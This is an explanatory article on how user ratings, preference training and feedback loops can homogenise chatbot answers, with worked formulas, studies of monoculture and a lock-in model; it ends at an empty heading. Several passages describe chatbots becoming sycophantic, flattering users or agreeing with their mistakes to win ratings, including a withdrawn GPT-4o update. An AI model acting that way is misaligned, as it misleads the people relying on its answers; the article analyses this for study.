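# Bias and groupthink in chatbots shaped by large user populations

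## How users' words and ratings shape a chatbot

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a vast set of numbers that a company adjusts through training until the program produces useful text. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users, and its rivals include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. More than a billion people now use chatbots, and the companies train their models partly on what those people type and how they rate the answers.

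That arrangement raises the questions of whether widely used chatbots converge on the same answers and opinions, and whether user feedback strengthens the shared patterns over time. Either could happen without the other, though people often conflate them. Chatbots could all give the same answer because every company trained on the same web pages, even without any user feedback. A company could also tune its chatbot ever more closely to its own users' tastes, making it less like its rivals' chatbots.

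### How training works

During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first. After enough text, its most likely guesses are words such as "right", "around" and "back", because those are the words people write there. Phrases and views that appear often in the documents also tend to become more likely in the model's output.

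After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, post-training. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely and answers like the lower-rated ones less likely. When the ratings represent what people like, this is called preference training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

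A single training run can involve more than a million practice answers, too many for people to read. Companies therefore train a second model, called a reward model, which learns from a sample of people's choices or reactions to score answers by how well people will receive them. In the usual setup, paid raters choose the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to score that answer higher. OpenAI combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written rules, and appeal to users. The weight it chooses to give each signal shapes how the finished chatbot behaves.

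### From one heart to a new model

Ordinary users influence a chatbot through user signals, which are anything a person does in the product that a company can read as approval or disapproval, such as giving a thumbs-up or a heart, continuing the chat, or coming back the next day. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta used one such signal. The researchers compared thumbs-up with hearts and chose hearts, partly because hearts correlated more strongly with people still using Meta AI in their second week. The same method could use thumbs-up instead.

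Say someone gets a friendly reply from Meta AI, presses on it and picks the heart.

1. The company labels the reply 1 and keeps it with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Replies without a heart get a 0.
2. Engineers assemble a million labelled replies. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they oversample until hearts make up a tenth of the set.
3. They train a small language model on this set to output one number, the probability that a given reply in a given conversation will get a heart. That is the reward model.
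4. A larger model practises on prompts from real users. It writes four replies to each, the reward model scores them, and the update moves the larger model towards the winner. Scores for helpfulness and safety act in the same run, on prompts of their own, and a penalty keeps the model from straying too far from where it started.
5. Meta randomly assigns users to the old version or a new one, and counts the hearts.

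When the heart score had a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, hearts rose by 28%. The absolute change was small, from about 1 heart per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The most visible difference was that the replies became more cheerful.

Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. Most of this context is lost when the reward model turns hearts into part of a general estimate of which replies people like. The new model then uses the resulting manner in every conversation, including the kinds that almost never receive a heart, so a small share of conversations can change how a chatbot talks to everyone.

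### Five routes from the public to the model

A large population can shape a chatbot through ratings in the product, text on the public web, the judgments of paid raters, logged conversations, and A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour.

Users' ratings can change a chatbot within weeks. Meta's training run took one to two days on 256 chips, and collecting the data can also be quick. If users give one heart per thousand messages, 100,000 hearts require roughly 100 million messages. ChatGPT's users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so a service of that size would collect that many hearts in about an hour. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year, each with new post-training.

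A/B tests are just as quick and don't require training on users' data. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. A version they like is more likely to be released. Han and colleagues found a way to take users' tastes into account even earlier. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users actually reacted with a heart, so they recommend checking that score before release, alongside helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

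Paid raters also influence a chatbot at the pace of preference training, but they are a small group following written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue for using hearts from users because they doubt that paid raters represent the public well.

Users' words reach a chatbot slowly through web text. OpenAI trains on public forums, blogs and posts, but a new forum post generally can't affect a chatbot until the next model generation, when a company pretrains a new base model. This isn't a strict rule, since OpenAI listed fresher data among the changes in one of its 2025 updates. OpenAI also increasingly uses synthetic data, some of it written by its own models, so later models can pick up an earlier model's habits without any user involvement.

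Logged conversations could influence a chatbot at either speed. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in place in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Later that year Anthropic (2025) began asking users to choose whether their chats could be used for training, and extended storage to five years for those who agree, long enough for one chat to be used in training several generations of models. ChatGPT users have to opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that even after they do, rating an answer allows the company to train on the whole conversation around it. The policies are vague about how much the logs count in training, and at which stage. Meta's hearts experiment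 shows one possible use, in which real users' prompts determined the situations the model was trained on.

### Who the users are

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The true number of people is probably lower. According to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the count is based on logins and browser cookies. Someone with two accounts, or two devices and no account, can be counted twice.

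In the United States, chatbot users tend to be younger and have higher incomes than the public as a whole. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots. The share was 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those 65 and older. Among upper-income adults it was 66%, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%) were almost equally likely to use chatbots, counting independents who lean toward either party. So if American users are pushing chatbots to one side politically, it isn't because one party uses them more, though the users who rate answers may differ from users overall.

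More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among adult users, those aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages in July 2025, the Harvard Gazette reported. The age balance is shifting, but people under 35 still account for the largest share of use, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

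A company that trains on chats and ratings gives more weight to people who produce more of them. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, while 4% told Gottfried and colleagues that they use one almost constantly. OpenAI excludes business accounts from training by default, and other users can opt out. If Meta's heart reactions are typical, users rate only a tiny fraction of the remaining chats. The people whose tastes influence the model are very likely heavier users than most, and American users already tend to be younger and better off than the general public.

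### Groupthink without a group

Commentators often call the feared result groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis gave the word its technical meaning in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He used it to describe a close-knit group under pressure whose members want so badly to stay united that they stop weighing the alternatives. Doubters keep quiet or are pushed to conform, and everyone takes the silence for agreement.

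Chatbot users don't fit this description. They don't meet, mostly don't know what other people have asked, have no group to be loyal to, and don't suppress one another's dissent. If answers or opinions converge anyway, the cause must be that models learned from the same documents, companies rewarded the same kinds of answer, or many people took advice from the same source. Many people do use chatbots for advice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations in which about half of all messages asked for information or advice.

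To counter groupthink, Janis advised leaders to bring in outside experts to challenge the group. This helps less if the experts have consulted the same chatbot as the group.

### Homogeneity, leaning and sycophancy

"Bias" refers to several things in this debate, and three of them need separate names. For example, a town might be arguing over whether to close its main street to cars, and many residents might ask a chatbot about the plan.

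If everyone who asks a chatbot about closing a street gets the same five considerations in the same order, the answers show homogeneity, which is similarity among answers to the same question, within one model or across several. If the answers favour closing the street however people phrase the question, they show a leaning, which is a consistent tilt toward some opinions, groups or options over others. If the chatbot tells a shopkeeper who hates the plan that it will ruin trade, and tells a cyclist who loves it that trade will boom, it shows sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse.

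A chatbot can show homogeneity, a leaning or sycophancy without the other two. Identical, balanced lists are homogeneous but don't lean either way. Ten different arguments for closing the street show a strong leaning but little homogeneity. Sycophancy can reduce homogeneity, because the chatbot's answers vary with its users' views. A sycophantic chatbot might therefore leave a town more divided than before, rather than push it toward groupthink.

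The patterns can also appear together in a single set of answers. Every resident might get the same warm opening and the same compliment on a thoughtful question, while residents with opposing views get opposite verdicts. Researchers would find the answers similar if they compared wording and different if they compared verdicts. If they asked the question without hinting at the asker's opinion, they would miss the sycophancy.

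### What a feedback loop needs

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a chatbot influences its users and then learns from what those users write or rate. It has four links:

1. The chatbot has some tendency, say a leaning towards closing streets to cars.
2. Users absorb it, in their opinions or in their way of writing.
3. A company collects the words or ratings that have changed as a result.
4. The company trains the next model on them, and the tendency survives or grows.

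The loop breaks if any link fails. Users may ignore the advice, or a company may filter out the affected data or overwhelm it with other material. Even if every link holds, the effect can be small. If users adopt only a little of the tendency, and their words make up only a small part of the next training set, each round adds less than the one before and the drift levels off.

Feedback can also change a chatbot without a loop in which the chatbot first influences its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and the company named users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor. People enjoyed agreement before chatbots existed, so ratings could pass that preference to the model in a single round of training.

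Outsiders can check some links in the loop much more easily than others. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for tendencies, and psychologists can run experiments on whether users absorb them. But companies collect data and retrain models internally, and King and colleagues found that their privacy policies often leave out essential information about their practices. To prove a complete loop, researchers would have to follow one tendency from a model to its users, into the training data, and into the next model. Some theorists also ask whether a belief could circulate this way until contrary evidence no longer dislodges it, which they call lock-in.

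## Theory: how one reward built from many people's choices narrows the answers

Even without a feedback loop, a single round of preference training can make a chatbot almost always give the answer that only a slight majority of raters preferred. Two formulas, simple enough to work through by hand, show how this happens. The first is for scoring the answers, and the second is for training on the scores.

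### From choices to a score

Suppose a company shows raters two answers to the resident who asked about closing the main street to cars. Answer A supports closing it, answer B opposes it, and 55% of the raters pick A.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that someone prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

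chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To train the reward model, engineers search for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. A 55% preference for A corresponds to a gap of about 0.20. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses this method to train Bradley-Terry reward models for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

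The formula fits a single person who wavers, picking A slightly more often than B. But it gives the same gap of 0.20 if 55% of the town is certain that A is better and 45% is just as certain that B is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but who may not resemble any actual person.

### From a score to near-unanimity

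The company then trains the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty grows as the new answer probabilities move away from the old ones, and a number called beta sets its weight. A small beta means a weak penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution to this problem, which earlier work had already derived:

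new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / beta)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is calculated for every answer and the results are then scaled to add up to 100%.

If the starting model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1. The reward gap of 0.20 multiplies those odds by exp(0.20 / beta). If beta is 1, the factor is 1.22 and the trained model gives A about 65% of the time. If beta is 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and A's share rises to about 92%. With beta at 0.05, the factor is 55 and the share is about 99%. The table shows the same calculation for three groups of raters.

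| Beta | 45% of raters prefer A | 51% prefer A | 55% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 69% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 77% | 99% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 99% | over 99.99% |

Developers typically choose a low beta, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). A beta in that range raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one answer and beta is 0.1, so the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

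If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on heads every time rather than 55% of the time. Similarly, each time a chatbot gives answer B, it gets 0.20 less reward than it could have, so training makes B rarer until the penalty stops it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without the penalty, an answer preferred by 51% of raters becomes 100% of the chatbot's answers.

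Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure causes the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The 51% example favours the second view, since the narrowing is worst without the penalty. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty both preserves variety and keeps the model close to where it started. A company that lowers beta so that the model can learn more from its raters therefore also gives up variety.

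### How much depends on the starting model

The formula still includes the old probabilities, so habits from pretraining can survive. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds don't change, whatever the value of beta, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Two story openings with equal rewards that start at 90% and 10% will stay there. So where raters have no preference, the chatbot keeps the defaults it learned from its documents, and chatbots that learned from similar documents will tend to share them.

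A lopsided starting model can also outweigh the raters' preferences. If it gives answer A 1% of the time and beta is 0.1, the 55% majority raises that to only 7%. Xiao and colleagues found that lopsided starting points are common. When they drew pairs of answers from two small models, one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is partly because longer answers are generally less probable.

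Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same mathematics to chatbots that agree with users' mistakes. If raters slightly favour replies that agree, the chatbot agrees more often, mostly on questions where the starting model was split between answers. The effect nearly vanishes where the starting model was confident of the facts. But with beta at 0.01, a 55% preference among raters for one answer would override even a starting model that gave the other answer 99% of the time.

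These percentages describe the endpoint of training, and real runs may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues note that developers can end training early, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove its source. The formula also assumes that the model can learn the ideal mix of answers for each question separately, whereas in a real model, training on one question affects the answers to others. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so a value of beta means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

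A company can get a similar result without retraining the chatbot by having it write several drafts and sending the user the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this also amplifies whatever is overrepresented among high-scoring answers. If the 60/40 starting model writes four drafts, at least one will support closing the street 97% of the time, and the resident will then see a draft that supports it. The size of the majority makes no difference, because the selection depends only on the order of the scores.

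The formula predicts uniform answers within one chatbot, but preference training makes rival chatbots alike only if their raters lean the same way. Suppose two companies start with the same 60/40 model and set beta to 0.05. If 55% of one company's raters prefer A, its chatbot supports closing the street 99% of the time. If only 45% of the other company's raters prefer A, its chatbot supports closing the street 3% of the time. A ten-point difference between the raters produces a gap of about 96 points between the chatbots.

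### When the majority's first choice loses

With more than two answers, the highest reward can go to an answer that most people would reject in favour of another. Suppose the raters see three replies about the street: A says to close it completely, B says to close it at weekends, and C says to leave it open. Of the raters, 55% rank them A, B, C. The other 45% rank them B, C, A, because they would accept a weekend closure but would rather keep the cars than lose them altogether. If the company has raters compare every pair equally often, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

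| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close it completely | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B: close it at weekends | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C: leave it open | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

A is the majority's first choice, but B gets the highest reward. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices imply that 63% of people would pick B over A, but only 45% do. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the trained chatbot recommends B, a weekend closure, about 99.5% of the time.

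Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. When the reward model lacks information about the differences between raters that explain their choices, it ranks answers by their average win rate. This is a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

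A Borda count isn't obviously a bad way for a town to decide. The weekend closure, B, is a compromise that nobody ranks last, and many residents might be happy with it. But B wins only because C is an option. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45.

This matters because the comparisons are rarely spread evenly. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the starting model writes the answers that people compare, so raters mostly see the answers it already tends to give. In the street example, B wins only if "leave it open" makes up more than a tenth of the answers the company draws for comparison, and below that A wins. The documents used in pretraining can therefore influence which answer wins by affecting which answers raters see.

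Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also gain by lying. If the 55% who want a full closure pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.45 and A wins with 0.55. A rater would have to care about the result and guess how others will vote, so this is more of a worry with an organised campaign than with ordinary users tapping a thumbs-up.

A more serious weakness is that a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, government aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little reading time, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

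They also proved that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it collects. The reward does rank answers by average benefit when raters differ only through random variation that affects every answer in the same way. Gölz and colleagues compared the best average satisfaction a chatbot could deliver with what RLHF delivers, looking for the populations where RLHF fails most badly. With a limit on drift, the ratio between the two can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their tastes more consistently. Because this is a worst-case result, a typical loss could be far smaller.

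### Many people, one adviser

When a chatbot's range of answers narrows, its users hear more similar answers. With the 60/40 starting model, two residents who ask about the street get opposite answers 48% of the time. After training with beta at 0.05, that falls to about 2%. If the chatbot is wrong, nearly everyone who trusts it will make the same mistake.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that plants a single crop. Shared errors can do harm even without such a disaster. Suppose five council members each check a yes-or-no fact with a separate source that is right 80% of the time, then vote. The majority will be right 94% of the time, because three or more of the sources seldom err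 at once. If all five instead ask one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each member is better informed, but the vote is right only 90% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a result of this kind for hiring. Two firms hire from the same pool in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice and loses the benefit of an independent ranking. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

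The loss can be small. It was about 4% of the total value of the people hired in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, or if the errors in the lists follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to many options. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the damage in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

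A small total loss can still fall heavily on a few people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied cases in which every decision-maker turns down the same person. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If the employers share one system, that rises to one in ten. Their measure divides the observed rate of such total failures by the rate expected from independent mistakes, which gives 100 in this example.

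Employers' systems can fail the same people without being identical. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data were consistently more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model, and depended on how developers adapted it to each task. These findings are a reason for caution about chatbots from different companies, because training on the same documents could give them the same blind spots, but later training could also make them differ.

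Chatbots also differ from hiring software in that users write their own questions and can ask for something unusual. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) models people, such as writers and artists, who use the same tool while competing for attention. Stronger competition leads them to produce more varied work, though still less varied than would be best for society. Competition probably has little effect when someone asks about a rash or a referendum, since they gain nothing from getting a different answer from their neighbour's.

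### When one answer is right

A chatbot should often give everyone the same answer, such as when people ask for the boiling point of water, rather than vary its answers in proportion to public opinion. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should contain information about the misconception but shouldn't assert it half the time.

Even disagreement among raters can be a poor reason to vary the answers. In a widely used set of ratings that Slocum and colleagues trained on, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that is probably carelessness or chance. If every rater is trying to pick the correct answer and each succeeds 55% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of a large group is almost certainly correct, so raising the probability of the majority's choice to 99% removes noise.

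The formula gives the same result even when the 55% share a mistake, so it would turn a common misconception into the chatbot's standard answer. A separate signal for accuracy can help if the company can reliably check the facts, but it can't settle the main street question, because people may agree about every fact and still want different things. Slocum and colleagues use the example of how best to reduce income inequality, with 55% of people choosing a higher minimum wage and the rest dividing among job training, a basic income and lower taxes on the wealthy. A chatbot that names the minimum wage 99% of the time makes people seem to agree much more than they do.

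Variety can also help when a problem has a correct answer but nobody knows how to reach it. Suppose raters prefer one approach to a geometry problem 60% of the time and another 40%, and only the less popular approach works. A chatbot that almost always tries the more popular approach will keep failing, while one that mixes the two will eventually succeed.

Matching the public's shares isn't an ideal remedy for contested questions either. It suits a restaurant chain that wants to predict what its customers will order, an example Xiao and colleagues use, but a resident who wants advice about the street gains little from a verdict picked at random. A reply that sets out the main positions and who holds them would serve residents better, and the chatbot could give all of them that same reply without taking a side. Companies could also train separate rewards for groups that disagree. With a single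 reward, a balanced reply has to score higher than the one-sided ones. The Borda count gives it a fair chance, because a reply that few people rank last can win without being most people's favourite.

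## Theory: models of a repeating loop between chatbot and users

One round of preference training can narrow a chatbot's answers. Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of what further effects a feedback loop could have over many rounds. The researchers disagree about how dangerous the loop is, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much people trust a chatbot and what other sources people can learn from.

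### The lock-in model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the boldest prediction, that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

Their model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, who all want to estimate the same number. Suppose the residents want to know how much trade the shops would lose if the main street closed to cars. Each round goes like this:

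1. Every user makes a new observation, say by asking a shopkeeper. Observations are right on average, but each has a random error.
2. Every user averages their own observations so far into a private estimate, and grows more confident in it as the observations add up.
3. The chatbot collects each user's overall opinion and confidence. It counts that confidence at a fraction λ1 (lambda-one), which stands for how strongly training picks up one user's views.
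4. The chatbot combines everything and tells all the users the result, along with its own confidence.
5. Each user combines the private estimate with the chatbot's latest answer, counting the chatbot's confidence at a fraction λ2. The result is the overall opinion that the chatbot collects next time.

A trust of 1 means weighting someone else's evidence as heavily as your own, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its claimed strength.

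Users mistakenly treat the chatbot as an independent source, when its answers partly consist of opinions they gave it earlier. The chatbot makes the same mistake about users, whose opinions partly reflect its earlier answers. Both therefore keep counting old evidence as new.

To see how much comes back, follow one resident's observation. The chatbot takes it in at a weight of λ1, then passes it to all N − 1 users, who each count it at λ1 × λ2. Added up over all the users, its weight after one round trip is (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. With 100 users and equal trust in both directions, that gives:

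| Trust each way | Weight after one round trip | After ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 38 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's overall opinion converges to the truth with probability 1 if the product is 1 or less, and with probability 0 if it is more than 1. The formula in the paper shows the private average, but the proof is about the overall opinion. The private average reaches the truth in either case because users never stop making honest observations. Qiu and colleagues also ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9 the beliefs reached the truth, at 1.0 they moved toward it but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 they settled on a wrong number in every run.

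Above the threshold, new observations don't correct the users' beliefs, because they arrive at a steady rate while the echoes of old ones multiply. With trust of 0.12 each way, the echoes grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so an observation from round 51 ends up counting about 1/9,100 as much as one from round 1.

But "false" in this theorem only means "not exactly right". In the same example, the final belief is a weighted average that depends mainly on the first ten or so rounds, which with 100 users is about a thousand observations. The model assumes that their errors are independent, so the average would typically miss the truth by only a few percent of the error in a single observation. Lock-in would do more harm if the early observations shared an error, or if the facts later changed. For example, if a new car park brought the shoppers back, the town's estimate would barely move.

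### How much trust is realistic

If the chatbot learns as much from each user however many users there are, a billion users and trust of 0.1 each way give a product of ten million, and lock-in seems unavoidable. But training is probably closer to taking an average, in which each person's share of the data halves when the number of people doubles. If λ1 is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the product is λ2. It then exceeds 1 only if people trust the chatbot's evidence more than their own, which they may well do on subjects they know little about. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and that a poll of five million people might sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

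They also argue that personalised chatbots would merely replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, the threshold becomes λ1 × λ2 = 1, so lock-in requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. A very sycophantic chatbot might meet that condition.

The model leaves out fact-checking and gives the chatbot almost no knowledge of its own, only one observation per round that is no better than any user's. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking and the chatbot's own knowledge as forces that could pull people away from lock-in. Above the threshold, an extra source of facts would bring the final value closer to the truth by improving the early evidence. It would not prevent lock-in, though, because the facts would also arrive at a steady rate and the echoes would outgrow them. To prevent lock-in, fact-checking would have to make people discount the chatbot,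 or make the company discount opinions that came from it.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train a model to change its estimate in response to new evidence but not to relayed copies of old evidence. This requires keeping track of where evidence came from. In a simulated loop, this training reduced the amplification.

### One model playing a hundred people

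Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions based on posts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The same model also played an authority, which the researchers described to the simulated people as an expert, although it took its views from the group.

The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for the young, whether the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling on election spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and restated their opinions in under ten words. A larger model then scored each opinion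 from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. The Ginsburg group started divided, with an average close to 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9.

The simulation supports the theory less than it seems to. The simulated people had instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to answer that the issue was complex, which probably pushed them toward the ends of the scale. No new evidence came in during the 200 rounds, so the simulation couldn't show whether people would have kept their views despite contrary evidence, which is what distinguishes lock-in from ordinary agreement. And people who keep moving toward a summary of the group's views will end up close together under almost any rule, so the surprising result is the Ginsburg group's move away from the middle.

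A simple explanation is that the same model played every participant. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) warns that a simulated population may move to one side because the model already leaned that way, rather than because any participant was persuasive. It also cites a comparison with real group discussions on more than a hundred topics, in which role-playing models converged more than the real groups did. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models changed their beliefs and conformed more than people did. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, a group's support for the correct answer can move outside the range its members started with. Averaging the members' opinions cannot produce that result, so the model itself must also be shifting the group.

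In an experiment by Chuang and colleagues, however, simulated people drifted toward accurate information, and so toward consensus, whatever character they were playing (described in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, 2026). So a model's own knowledge can act as the independent source that the lock-in formulas mostly leave out, at least on factual questions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) notes that groups of simulated people split up when researchers built in confirmation bias.

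### Conventions among groups of models

A simpler experiment, with no authority and no opinions, helps show how far the shared model explains the convergence. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five turns and was not told that it belonged to a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three models from Meta's Llama family and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

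Every group came to use a single letter. Groups using three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. But a simple mathematical version of the game, with no language model, converges in much the same way, as do human players in similar experiments. A reward for matching is therefore enough to produce agreement, even without a shared model.

Some letters won far more often than chance would predict, and the favourites differed between models. When a Llama 3.1 agent had to choose between Q and M without any history, it picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to even for the researchers to detect a bias. By the third turn, M's share had risen to 56.3%, because the model reacted to failure differently depending on which letters were involved. After two particular mismatches it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same mismatches with the letters swapped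 it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents then met M more often in successful turns, which made them use it more.

A group can develop a bias that doesn't show up when researchers test its members one at a time. In the lock-in simulation, even if a check had shown that GPT-4.1 nano had no initial view about Ginsburg, the model could still have biased the result.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any planted agents. The durability of a convention therefore depends on the model's tendencies as well as on how many agents already follow it.

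Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have recognised the game from research papers in their training data and reproduced the known result. They also argue that the game's rules favour agreement, since players in the classic version drop all other words once they match. That objection applies less well to this version, because the language models got a record of recent turns and no instructions on how to use it. Recognising the game could explain why the groups agreed, but it doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.1 preferred M to Q.

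The objection to Qiu and colleagues' simulation therefore applies more to the direction of the drift than to the convergence. A group of several different models would be a better test, but Flint Ashery and colleagues didn't try one either. Researchers could also compare an authority that learns from the group with one that doesn't. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical method for separating the agents' influence on each other from the model's own biases.

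Groups of agents don't always merge. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024), an online society of 33,299 chatbots formed communities around shared languages and similar posts.

### Model collapse

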